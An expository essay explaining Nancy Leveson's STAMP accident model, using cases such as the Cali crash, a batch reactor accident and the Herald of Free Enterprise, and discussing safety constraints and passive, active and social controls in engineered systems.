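# Safety as a system property enforced by control: Leveson's STAMP model and what it assumes about the parts it controls

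## Accidents as chains of failures, and why Leveson wanted another model

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen in systems where software, machinery, people and organisations interact, such as aircraft, chemical plants and public water supplies. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In the older view in safety engineering, an accident is the end of a chain of failures, and engineers prevent it by making the parts less likely to fail. Leveson argues that an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as its designers intended.

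### Losses, hazards, reliability and feedback

A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for practising engineers, count death and injury as losses, but also damage to a vehicle, a leak of sensitive information and a failed scientific mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In their example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power station kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control whether the material gets out, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight could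 crash, but it has to fly to do its job, so being in the air is not a hazard, whereas flying too close to another aircraft is.

*Reliability* is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. A *component failure* occurs when a component does not meet its specification. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

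The *feedback loop* comes from control engineering, and a thermostat is the usual example. The thermostat is the *controller*, and its goal is to keep the air in a room, the *controlled process*, between 19 and 21 degrees. A sensor sends the thermostat the current temperature as *feedback*. When the reading drops to 19, the thermostat switches the heating on, which is a *control action*, and when the reading reaches 21, it switches the heating off. If an open window lets in cold air, the falling temperature is enough to bring the heating back on. A loop like this can also go wrong when every part meets its specification. If the sensor is directly above a radiator, for example, the heating will go off while the rest of the room is still cold.

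### Breaking the chain

Event-chain models describe an accident as a sequence in which each event directly causes the next. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a pressurised tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure workers or damage equipment. Chains can branch, and engineers often draw them as trees. A fault tree starts from the loss and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree starts from a first failure and works forwards.

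If an accident is a chain of events, the obvious way to prevent it is to break the chain somewhere. For the tank, Leveson lists the usual measures: coating the metal to keep moisture off it, making the walls thicker, fitting a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lowering the operating pressure as the tank ages, and putting up mesh screens to catch the fragments.

Another standard remedy is redundancy, in which a second part does the same job if the first one fails. If a relief valve fails to open once in every 100 demands, and a second valve fails equally often and independently, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. Probabilistic risk assessment applies the same kind of calculation to whole systems. Analysts assign a probability to each event in a chain and combine these probabilities into an overall probability of loss.

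That calculation assumes that the valves fail independently. If one maintenance crew neglects both valves, the true figure may be much closer to one in 100. Leveson gives the example of offshore oil platforms, where the pressure to use inferior materials in the foundation may also affect the steel frame that stands on it. Redundancy also adds new parts that can fail. Leveson reports that a NASA experimental aircraft flew with two versions of its computer-based control system, and every software problem that testers found in flight came from the extra system that managed the redundancy. The much simpler control software worked perfectly.

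Leveson grants that the chain model works well for losses that come from physical failures and for relatively simple systems, and the tank is such a case. But she finds gaps even there. A firm under financial pressure may put off lowering the operating pressure indefinitely, and a later change to the plant may have people working beside the tank. The chain leaves out both because neither is a failure event.

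### Cali and the search for a root cause

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot had asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach, which has the same name as a radio beacon, and later typed R into the flight management system, the computer supplying navigation information. The approach chart identified Rozo as R, but in the computer R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The pilot needed to type all four letters to select Rozo. The aircraft then turned towards the mountains.

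Everyone agrees that the pilot made the request and then typed R, but they disagree about what connects the two events. Leveson lists seven possible links, shown in the left-hand column. The right-hand column gives the remedies each link would suggest to an investigator.

| Link between the request and the typing of R | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|
| In the rush to descend, the captain entered the waypoint without the normal check by the other pilot | Stricter cockpit procedure |
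| The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path | Retraining or discipline for pilots |
| The chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo | Matching identifiers |
| The computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the closest one with that identifier | A redesigned display |
| The airline had not warned crews about duplicate identifiers or trained them properly in the computer's logic | Better airline training |
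| Jeppesen-Sanderson, the supplier of the charts and the navigation database, had not told airlines how the two differed | Notices from the supplier |
| No single worldwide standard covered electronic navigation databases | An international standard |

In 2004 Leveson wrote that each of these links "fully explains (according to formal logic) the event sequence". That is too strong, because each link looks like one contributing condition among several. The mismatch between chart and computer did not force anyone to skip a check, and the skipped check would have mattered much less if the identifiers had matched. By 2011 she claimed only that each link "could serve as an explanation", which is enough for her argument. An investigator who calls one link the cause is making a choice that the agreed facts leave open, and that choice determines whether a pilot, an airline, a database company or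 a standards body has to change.

The analyst also chooses where the chain begins. Every event follows from earlier ones, so in practice the "root cause" is the event where the analyst stopped tracing back, rather than the origin of all the others. Leveson gives several reasons for stopping. The event may be of a familiar kind, depart from a standard, or be the first one, working backwards, that somebody could have corrected. The evidence may run out, or the organisation may find the event politically acceptable as an explanation and earlier ones embarrassing. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom she cites on this point, suggested that investigators often stop at an operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being.

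People can die as a result of this choice. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and the plane landed safely only because the pilot had taught himself to fly it with the engines alone. Federal investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended design changes. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and limited its fix to keeping handlers from forcing the door. Yet the incident had also shown that the outside handle could appear properly closed when the door was not. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

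An analyst using event chains can put all seven Cali links, or the design of a door, into the tree, but Leveson wants a model that leads the analyst to look for such things in the first place. Earlier attempts to add them had not gone well. In the 1970s the safety engineer William Johnson tried to build management into fault trees with his Management Oversight Risk Tree, and by Leveson's account ended up with a checklist of hundreds of questions. One is whether top executives showed concern for safety by "vigorous, visible personal action". Questions this general are usable because they fit any organisation, but for the same reason an analyst can learn only a limited amount from them.

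### Accidents without a failure

Some accidents involve no failure that could start a chain. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term *system accident* and thought such accidents were inevitable in certain technologies. Leveson uses the term for accidents that arise from interactions among components, and distinguishes them from component failure accidents, which arise when one or more components break down. In her later book she calls system accidents component interaction accidents.

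Leveson and Thomas give a mild example from the Washington State car ferries. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled its cars if they moved with the engine off. Parked cars on a ferry do exactly that, so the rental cars would not start when they reached port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them off. A better-made device would not have helped, because this one worked as the company intended.

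Leveson expects more accidents of this kind as software spreads. Software does not wear out and keeps executing the instructions its programmers wrote, even in situations they never considered. She scorns fault trees with boxes labeled "Software Fails," because software is a design without a physical body, and she asks what it would mean for a design to fail.

If human error means any departure from written procedure, investigators will almost always find one, because people working under time pressure constantly depart from procedures. Workers can even put pressure on management without striking by following every rule, which lowers productivity. Leveson is therefore not surprised that investigators attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operators, and she concludes little from the figure. She would rather know why the departure seemed reasonable at the time.

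### What Leveson built on

Leveson came to safety by chance, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her during her first week on a computer science faculty. He was struggling with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project and had already tried several of her colleagues. By about 2000, as Leveson recalls in the preface to her book, she was discouraged because engineers were carrying out safety analyses diligently, but the analyses did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She decided that their underlying assumptions no longer suited the systems people were building.

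Leveson took her new assumptions from systems theory, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s and deals with systems whose parts affect one another too strongly to be studied separately. One source was W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. Leveson's four conditions for controlling a process come from Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A thermostat meets all four, though its model may be little more than the latest temperature reading.

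Leveson took from the British systems theorist Peter Checkland the principle that control always means imposing constraints, and that any description of control needs at least two levels, with the upper one constraining the lower.

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung drew risk management as a stack of levels, from government at the top through regulators and industry associations, the company, its management and its staff, down to the hazardous work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, and reports, reviews and logs pass up it. Rasmussen also described how organisations under cost pressure drift towards the limits of safe operation. Leveson adopted the upper levels but thought the two men had not gone far enough, since they still described what happened at each level as a chain of events and took the engineering design of the equipment as given. STAMP also applies the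 idea of control to the equipment itself and to the process by which engineers develop it.

### The model and the methods

The 2004 paper appeared in the journal *Safety Science*. *Engineering a Safer World* (copyright 2011, though Leveson usually dates it 2012) sets out the theory at length and adds methods for using it. The *STPA Handbook* came out in March 2018, a companion handbook on accident analysis in 2019, and a textbook, *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, in 2023. In April 2026, Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* restated the case for STAMP to the process industries, which have adopted her methods less than aviation, defence and car-making have. She presents STAMP there as an extension of the older assumptions that still includes component failures. She also defines risk by how effectively the controls can keep a system within its constraints, whereas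 the traditional definition multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity.

Like the chain of failures, STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, not a method of analysis. Engineers need methods built on it, just as fault trees are built on the chain. The two most widely used are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Engineers use STPA during design, in four steps, to find out how control over a hazard could break down. Investigators use CAST after an accident to find out why the existing controls did not prevent it. Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case of STAMP, and infer that tools built on STAMP can include every result of the older ones. This inference is about what the model can represent. Only comparisons between working teams can show whether a team using STPA actually finds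 more than one using a fault tree, because that also depends on the analysts.

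## Why safety is a property of the whole system and reliability is not enough

The anti-theft devices on the Washington State ferries worked as the rental company intended, but the ferries still stopped. Leveson explains such cases by calling safety an *emergent property*. Safety arises from how a system's components interact, so nobody can assess it by examining one component alone.

### What Leveson means by emergence

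Systems theorists describe a complex system as a hierarchy of levels, each more complex than the one below. In a chemical plant, valves, pumps and sensors might form the lowest level, a reactor and its cooling system the next, and the whole plant and its staff the level above that. Each level has properties that make no sense at the level below.

Leveson considers it meaningless to talk about the safety of a valve without describing the plant around it. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by opening and closing it 10,000 times on a test bench and recording how often it meets its specification. The same test cannot show whether the valve is safe, because that depends on what is in the pipe, where the pipe leads and what the rest of the plant does when the valve opens. A valve that releases steam above a roof may be harmless, while an identical valve that releases chlorine beside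 a walkway could kill someone.

Reliability also depends on a component's surroundings, because it is the probability that the component works under given conditions. A valve that works for years in clean water may jam within weeks in slurry. But engineers can list the relevant conditions, such as temperature, pressure and type of fluid, and reproduce them on a test bench, whereas testing whether the valve is safe would require reproducing the plant.

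A property can belong to a whole without being emergent. A plant's mass, for example, is the sum of the masses of its parts, regardless of how they are arranged, but its safety can't be calculated by adding up the safety of its valves and pumps.

Some philosophers use "emergence" in a stronger sense, for properties that nobody could derive even from complete knowledge of the parts and how they fit together. Leveson calls emergent properties "irreducible", but her argument does not depend on this stronger sense. It requires only that safety depends on how the parts interact with each other and with their environment. Engineers cannot tell whether a system is safe from the parts alone, but they may be able to if they also know how the parts are connected, and they rely on this when they use STPA during design.

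### The batch reactor

Leveson takes her clearest example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who reported an accident at a batch reactor in England. A batch reactor makes a chemical one load at a time. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which removes heat by turning hot vapour from the reactor back into liquid. The computer also received signals from sensors around the plant. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was.

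The accident happened in six steps:

1. The catalyst went into the reactor.
2. The computer began to increase the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A signal reached the computer that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, so the water stayed at its low rate.
5. The reactor overheated.
6. The relief valve opened and the contents of the reactor escaped into the atmosphere.

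The relief valve worked as intended. It opened before the pressure could burst the vessel, and this released the chemicals. The rule about faults was also reasonable. Operators can presumably diagnose a plant more easily if nothing else is changing, and for most of a batch the rule would have done no harm. But just after the catalyst was added, leaving the controls unchanged kept the cooling too low.

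According to Leveson, no component failed, and more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Whether she is right depends on what caused the signal, and she does not say whether the oil really was low. If the oil had run down through ordinary use, nothing had failed. If the gearbox was leaking or the sensor gave a false reading, a more reliable gearbox or sensor would have prevented the accident that day. But the rule covered faults anywhere in the plant, so a different signal at the same point in a later batch would have had the same result.

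### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the oil runs down to the alarm level through ordinary use in 1 batch in 100, and that the alarm is equally likely to come at any point in the batch. Suppose also that for 2% of the batch time the catalyst is in the reactor and the cooling is still low. The chance that an alarm comes during that time is:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 batch in 5,000.

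A plant that runs 1,000 batches a year would then enter the hazardous state about once every five years with every part working. We also suppose that ordinary breakdowns, such as a failed water pump, cause the same hazard in another 1 batch in 5,000. The table shows the number of hazards per 10,000 batches for four versions of this imaginary plant.

| Version of the plant | Hazards from broken parts | Hazards from the alarm rule | Total |
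|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Parts break half as often | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Parts never break | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Original parts, but the computer raises the water to full flow before it leaves the controls alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More reliable parts make this plant safer, but even perfect parts cannot bring the total below 2. Changing the rule helps as much as perfect parts would, without making any part more reliable.

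How often the hazard occurs also depends on when the alarms happen. If the gearbox works hardest just after the catalyst goes in, half of the alarms might come during the dangerous 2% of the batch. The hazard would then occur in 1 batch in 200 (0.01 × 0.5), 25 times as often as if the alarms were spread evenly over the batch. An engineer who tested the gearbox, the sensor and the computer separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

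### The argument, and whether a bad specification is a failure

Leveson's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A component is reliable to the extent that it meets its specification.
2. All the components of a system can meet their specifications while the system is in a hazardous state.
3. Making components more reliable only makes them meet their specifications more often.
4. Therefore, a system made of perfectly reliable components can still be unsafe.

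Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 3 follows from it, so the argument depends on premise 2. One real case is enough to establish premise 2. The reactor is such a case if the oil had run down through ordinary use. Leveson offers another, the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999.

The conclusion does not establish how many accidents are of this kind. Leveson expects them to become more common because engineers can no longer anticipate or test most of the interactions in a design, as they once could. She also believes that most accidents involving software are of this kind. Both claims are about frequency, so a few well-chosen cases cannot settle them.

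Leveson argues that the reactor's computer did not fail in the engineering sense, because it met its requirements, even though the result was undesirable in the plant as a whole. This is her answer to the objection that the specification was bad and that a bad specification is itself a failure. A component with no requirements, stated or assumed, could not fail, because any behaviour would be acceptable.

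An objector can define "failure" more broadly than engineers do, as anything that contributes to a loss. Accidents then come from failures by definition, but the usual remedies for failure no longer work on everything the word covers. A second computer with the same instructions would also have kept the water low, and a test of the computer against its specification would have found no defect. A reviewer could not have spotted the problem from the rule about faults without also knowing that the catalyst goes in before the water reaches full flow.

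The objection is harder to answer if it is about the designers. Leveson insists that the people who develop a system are part of what has to be controlled. They were presumably supposed to design a safe plant, so by her own definition they failed. This seems right, and it means that "no component failed" can be true only of the finished plant. Leveson does not claim that nobody made a mistake, and she calls the problem an error in the overall system design. But "design a safe plant" is a requirement about the whole plant, and nobody can tell whether the designers met it by checking the valves, pumps and programs one at a time. Even if we call the designers' mistake a failure, we still need to analyze the whole system.

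### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes the chemicals it was built to make while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that nuclear power stations of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. The chemical plant is the better example because the calculated figure may be wrong.

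A system can also be safe but unreliable. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it goes into a safe state when something breaks. A railway signal that turns red whenever it loses power may delay trains every week, but these failures will not cause a collision.

Making a system more reliable sometimes makes it less safe. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside may be higher and the damage worse. Conversely, the most effective protections against detonating a nuclear weapon by accident also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

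Human operators are reliable, in this sense, when they follow their procedures. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where part of the core melted in 1979, the operators followed their training, and Leveson counts this among the reasons for the accident. Other operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances, and Leveson calls them unreliable but safe. She notes that employers praise operators when a departure from procedure turns out well and punish them for being unreliable when it turns out badly.

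Leveson extends the point to organisations with Rasmussen's analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The ship normally worked a different route, and at high spring tides the loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach its upper car deck, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the doors were shut, but he had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easier but let the water run to one side when the ship turned.

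The open doors alone would not have sunk the ship. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. According to Leveson, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, but none of them knew how those decisions would combine. The case is less clear than the reactor, because the man who should have closed the doors was asleep and did not do his job. But other people's decisions had created a situation in which that lapse could sink the ship.

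### Perrow and the high-reliability school

After Three Mile Island, Perrow concluded that a sufficiently complicated system is bound to have accidents caused by interactions alone, which he called "normal" accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties his argument depends on. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand straight away. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part quickly affects many others. A loosely coupled system has more slack, so a problem in one place can often stay there.

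Perrow reasoned that in an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects will spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Engineers usually respond by adding backups and safety devices, but these add more parts and interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that people should not build the ones whose accidents would be catastrophic.

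Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations do very dangerous work and rarely have accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called them high reliability organisations. They credited the good records to a shared commitment to safety, learning from near misses, ample backups, and letting the people closest to a problem deal with it. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

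Leveson and colleagues think that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confuse safety with reliability. Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure, and the high-reliability researchers assume that there will be no accidents if every person and part is reliable. As a result, both focus too much on redundancy. The high-reliability researchers recommend it, while Perrow sees its dangers and infers that nothing else will work either. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. These measures add little complexity and sometimes reduce it. Engineers also don't need to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

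Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's classification of industries with their accident records. Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He puts manufacturing at the safer end, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

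The record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence against him than it looks. If an accident happens on average once in 200 years, the chance of 60 years without one is about 74%. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that people can read the many known near misses as proof of either good defences or good luck.

Their criticism of the high-reliability school is more convincing. Researchers who study only organisations with good safety records cannot tell whether the habits they observe caused those records, because organisations with bad records may have the same habits. Roberts's test for high reliability is also very easy to pass. She calls an organisation highly reliable if it has avoided a catastrophe tens of thousands of times when one could have happened. Dulac and colleagues point out that in most hazardous work one can imagine a catastrophe at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an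 organisation could have an accident every day and still pass.

The organisations in these studies were also unusually easy to keep safe. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". NASA had nothing like that knowledge of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed the Shuttle to fly despite problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

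The carrier's practice of letting a sailor abort a landing does not carry over to other systems. The sky around a carrier is usually almost empty, so an aircraft that breaks off its landing is nearly always safe. Pilots at busy airports have aborted landings for good reasons and come too close to another aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. As with the valve, whether aborting is safe depends on the surroundings, and the pilot may not have that information.

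Dulac and colleagues note that if air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe because they are loosely coupled, their safety records support Perrow. They accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but unlike Perrow, they think engineers can usually avoid both because simpler and looser designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals". They offer no count to support "usually". Leveson and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2009 that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Perrow could therefore still be right about systems that cannot do their job without tight coupling. People would have to decide whether the benefits of those systems are worth the remaining risk. Dulac and colleagues regard that as a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not answer.

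## Safety constraints: what they are, how they differ from goals, how they are enforced

Safety depends on how components interact, so keeping a system safe means limiting those interactions. Leveson calls such a limit a *safety constraint* and makes it the most basic concept in STAMP, in place of the failure event.

### Ruling out the hazardous states

Leveson defines a safety constraint as a relation between system variables that marks out the non-hazardous states. In her example, electrical equipment sits behind an access door, and the power must never be on while the door is open. This rules out one of the four combinations of power and door. An open door is harmless if the power is off, and live equipment is harmless behind a closed door, so whether the system meets the constraint depends on both variables together.

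Leveson and Thomas (2018) derive safety constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard is that two aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. They also allow constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred. If two aircraft come too close, the system must detect this and prevent a collision. At this stage the constraint should not specify how, because an engineer who writes "install a collision avoidance system" may overlook a better solution.

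A constraint is useful only if people can tell which states it rules out. One of Leveson's longest examples is TCAS, the airliner system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. One constraint is that TCAS must very rarely reverse its advice once the pilot has seen it. Leveson admits that the original wording, "extremely rare", is vague and untestable, and she found no definition in the TCAS documents. A related and much clearer constraint forbids TCAS from reversing its advice when the aircraft are four seconds or less from their closest approach.

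Constraints can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must also be able to get out anywhere in an emergency. If the train stops in a tunnel and a carriage catches fire, opening the doors violates the first constraint and keeping them shut violates the second. Leveson's list resolves the conflict by adding an exception for emergencies to the first constraint. To enforce that exception, somebody or something on the train has to be able to tell whether there is an emergency. Constraints also depend on where the doors are used, since the same doors in an office building would need to open whenever anyone asks.

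### Why Leveson separates goals from constraints

A goal is what a system is meant to achieve, and a constraint limits how it may do so. TCAS is meant to help keep aircraft apart, and one constraint is that it must not interfere with air traffic control on the ground. Leveson points out that if the goal were to avoid interference, the best solution would be not to build TCAS. Some constraints exist for reasons other than safety. For example, TCAS had to use the transponders that aircraft already carried because airlines could not have afforded much new equipment. Leveson wants engineers to record goals, safety constraints and other constraints separately so that they can see the tradeoffs between them.

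Some notation makes the difference clearer. It is an illustration and does not come from Leveson. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let *J* measure how well the system achieves its goal, for example by the value of what a factory produces. A controller that treats safety as a constraint solves this problem:

maximise *J*, using only actions that keep the system in *S* at all times.

Leveson described controllers in similar terms in 2026, as issuing control actions so that a process achieves its goals while satisfying its constraints. The alternative is to make safety one more term in a weighted objective:

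maximise *J* − *w* × *V*,

where *V* is the number of times the system leaves *S*, and *w* is the penalty for each time.

Suppose a machine jams, and switching it off while a technician clears the jam costs $200 in lost output. If the firm sets the penalty for working with the door open and the power on at $150, the weighted objective favours leaving the power on. A penalty of $300 reverses the decision, but only until the price of the product doubles and the lost output is worth $400. The constraint forbids working with the door open and the power on, however much the lost output is worth.

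The weighted objective also hides conflicts. If no action can keep the system in *S*, the constrained problem has no solution, and the engineers discover that they have to change the design. The weighted problem still has a solution, the violation with the smallest penalty, and nothing alerts the engineers that every option was unsafe.

A penalty produces the same decisions as a constraint if it is larger than anything the firm could gain from a violation. But to set that penalty, someone has to know the largest possible gain in advance, and a constraint requires no such estimate.

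A harder objection is that people must weigh safety against other goals somewhere, because no useful system is free of risk. Air traffic controllers could make collisions between airliners impossible by grounding them all. Letting aircraft fly closer together allows more to land each hour but leaves a smaller margin for error. Leveson accepts that every system has several goals and constraints, and that engineers have to make trade-offs among them. For example, a higher sensitivity setting on TCAS protects more of the airspace around the aircraft but gives the pilot more unnecessary warnings.

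The trade-off between safety and output remains when goals are separated from constraints, but different people make it, and at a different time. The designers and regulators who choose a minimum separation between aircraft weigh safety against traffic once, with time to think, and a controller with a long queue is not allowed to weigh them again. However, a controller that maximises *J* within *S* will often operate at the edge of *S*, where pressure for output tends to push systems anyway, so the designers must leave a margin when they define *S*.

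### From the overheated reactor to the water valve

Leveson uses the batch reactor accident to show how engineers turn a constraint on a whole system into a requirement for one component. The reactor overheated because its computer kept the cooling water flowing at a low rate when an alarm came in. Overheating is the hazard, and each design decision then leads to a more specific constraint.

| Applies to | Constraint | Design decision that leads to the next constraint |
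|---|---|---|
| The reactor | The temperature must always stay below a certain level | Cool the reactor with a reflux condenser |
| The cooling system | Water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added | Let software operate the valves |
| The software | The water valve must always be open when the catalyst valve is open | |

In her 2004 paper, Leveson worded the last constraint differently: the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

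The software could have met this requirement without preventing the accident. Suppose the computer starts to open the water valve, then opens the catalyst valve while the water valve is still opening. When the water valve is 20% open, the alarm comes and the computer leaves everything as it is. The reactor overheats, although the software has met the 2004 requirement because the water valve opened first. It has also met the 2011 version, unless "open" means fully open. In Leveson's account, the computer had only just begun to increase the water flow, so the real program may have opened the valves in the right order.

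A more systematic method finds this gap. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a 2016 set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, takes each command the computer can give and lists in a table how it could cause the hazard. The command might be missing, wrong in the circumstances, too early or late, or stopped too soon. One entry for the water valve is that the computer stops opening it before it is fully open, which is what happens when the computer freezes the controls. The slides then turn entries in the table into constraints. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for this step, such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G". The slides do not state a constraint for the half-open valve, but the same method produces one: the computer must not stop opening the water valve until it is fully open.

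This new constraint contradicts the old instruction to leave everything alone after a fault, so the programmers would have to decide which takes priority. They could avoid the conflict by keeping the catalyst valve shut until the water valve is fully open. If an alarm froze the controls while the water valve was still moving, the reactor would not yet contain any catalyst.

There are other gaps. The 2011 requirement would let the computer shut off the water as soon as the catalyst valve closes, although the reaction presumably continues after that. If an alarm comes while catalyst is going in, the catalyst valve could stay open and let in too much. A fully open water valve also provides no cooling if the pump has stopped.

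These gaps all appeared when the designers replaced one variable with another that was easier to control. They wanted to limit the temperature, so they specified a flow of water, and to get that flow they specified a valve position. Each replacement relies on an assumption, for example that an open valve means enough water. An engineer can check a derived constraint by looking for a state that satisfies it but violates the constraint above it, such as the valve at 20%. If no such state exists, the derived constraint is sufficient, given the assumptions. But the check covers only the states the engineer thinks of, and the original programmers did not think of an alarm just after the catalyst went in.

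### Passive, active and social controls

A constraint has no effect until something enforces it. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include fences, computers and laws. The constraint on the power and the door shows how differently these work.

| Kind of control | How it keeps the power off while the door is open | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The circuit runs through the door, so opening the door breaks it | The wiring stays as the designers left it |
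| Active | A sensor detects the open door, and a controller cuts the power | The sensor, the controller and the switch all work, and work fast enough |
| Social | Workers must lock the switch in the off position before they open the door | Workers know the rule and have reason to follow it |

Some *passive controls*, such as containment vessels, fences and hard hats, keep a system safe just by being there. Others rely on a physical principle such as gravity. On old railways, a cable held up the arm of a semaphore signal, and if the cable broke, weights pulled the arm down to "stop". Leveson suggests that the reactor's designers could have used a mechanical interlock that kept the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. It would need to keep the catalyst valve shut until the water valve was fully open, or it would have the same gap as the software.

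Leveson calls the circuit through the door "simple and foolproof". It is simple, but an electrician in a hurry can bypass it with a short piece of wire. Ice could also have held up the semaphore's arm. The great advantage of passive controls is that they can fail in only a few ways, but they still depend on their surroundings and on people leaving them alone.

*Active controls* must detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. If a technician can open the door and touch the equipment within one second, a control that needs 0.3 seconds for each of these four steps will cut the power 0.2 seconds too late, even if every part works. Each step also relies on equipment that can break down or lose power.

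The hazard itself can disable an active control. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned in 2013. Its smoke-removal system worked by moving valves in the cooling ducts. When the battery malfunctioned, the unit that powered this system shut down too, so the valves could not move and the smoke stayed near the cabin.

Engineers use active controls anyway because these controls weigh less, work over long distances and can do things that passive barriers like fences and interlocks cannot, such as keeping two airliners apart in open sky.

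*Social controls* work by influencing what people do. Leveson includes regulation, the courts, insurance, company policy, culture and self-interest. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson gives "lockout/tagout", the procedure in the last row of the table, as a way to enforce the constraint on the power and the door. Workers lock the power off and attach a warning tag. The padlock is a passive control once it is on the switch, but workers put it there only because the rule requires it.

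Leveson gives an example from finance of a social control that disappeared. According to one explanation of the financial crisis, investment bankers had been careful while they were risking their own money. When the banks sold shares to the public, the risk passed to shareholders and others who had little control over the bankers. No one was responsible for replacing the bankers' self-interest as a safety device because it had never been designed as one. Leveson and Thomas say only that incentives can "partially" control human behaviour, and a rule controls it even less if no one checks whether people obey it.

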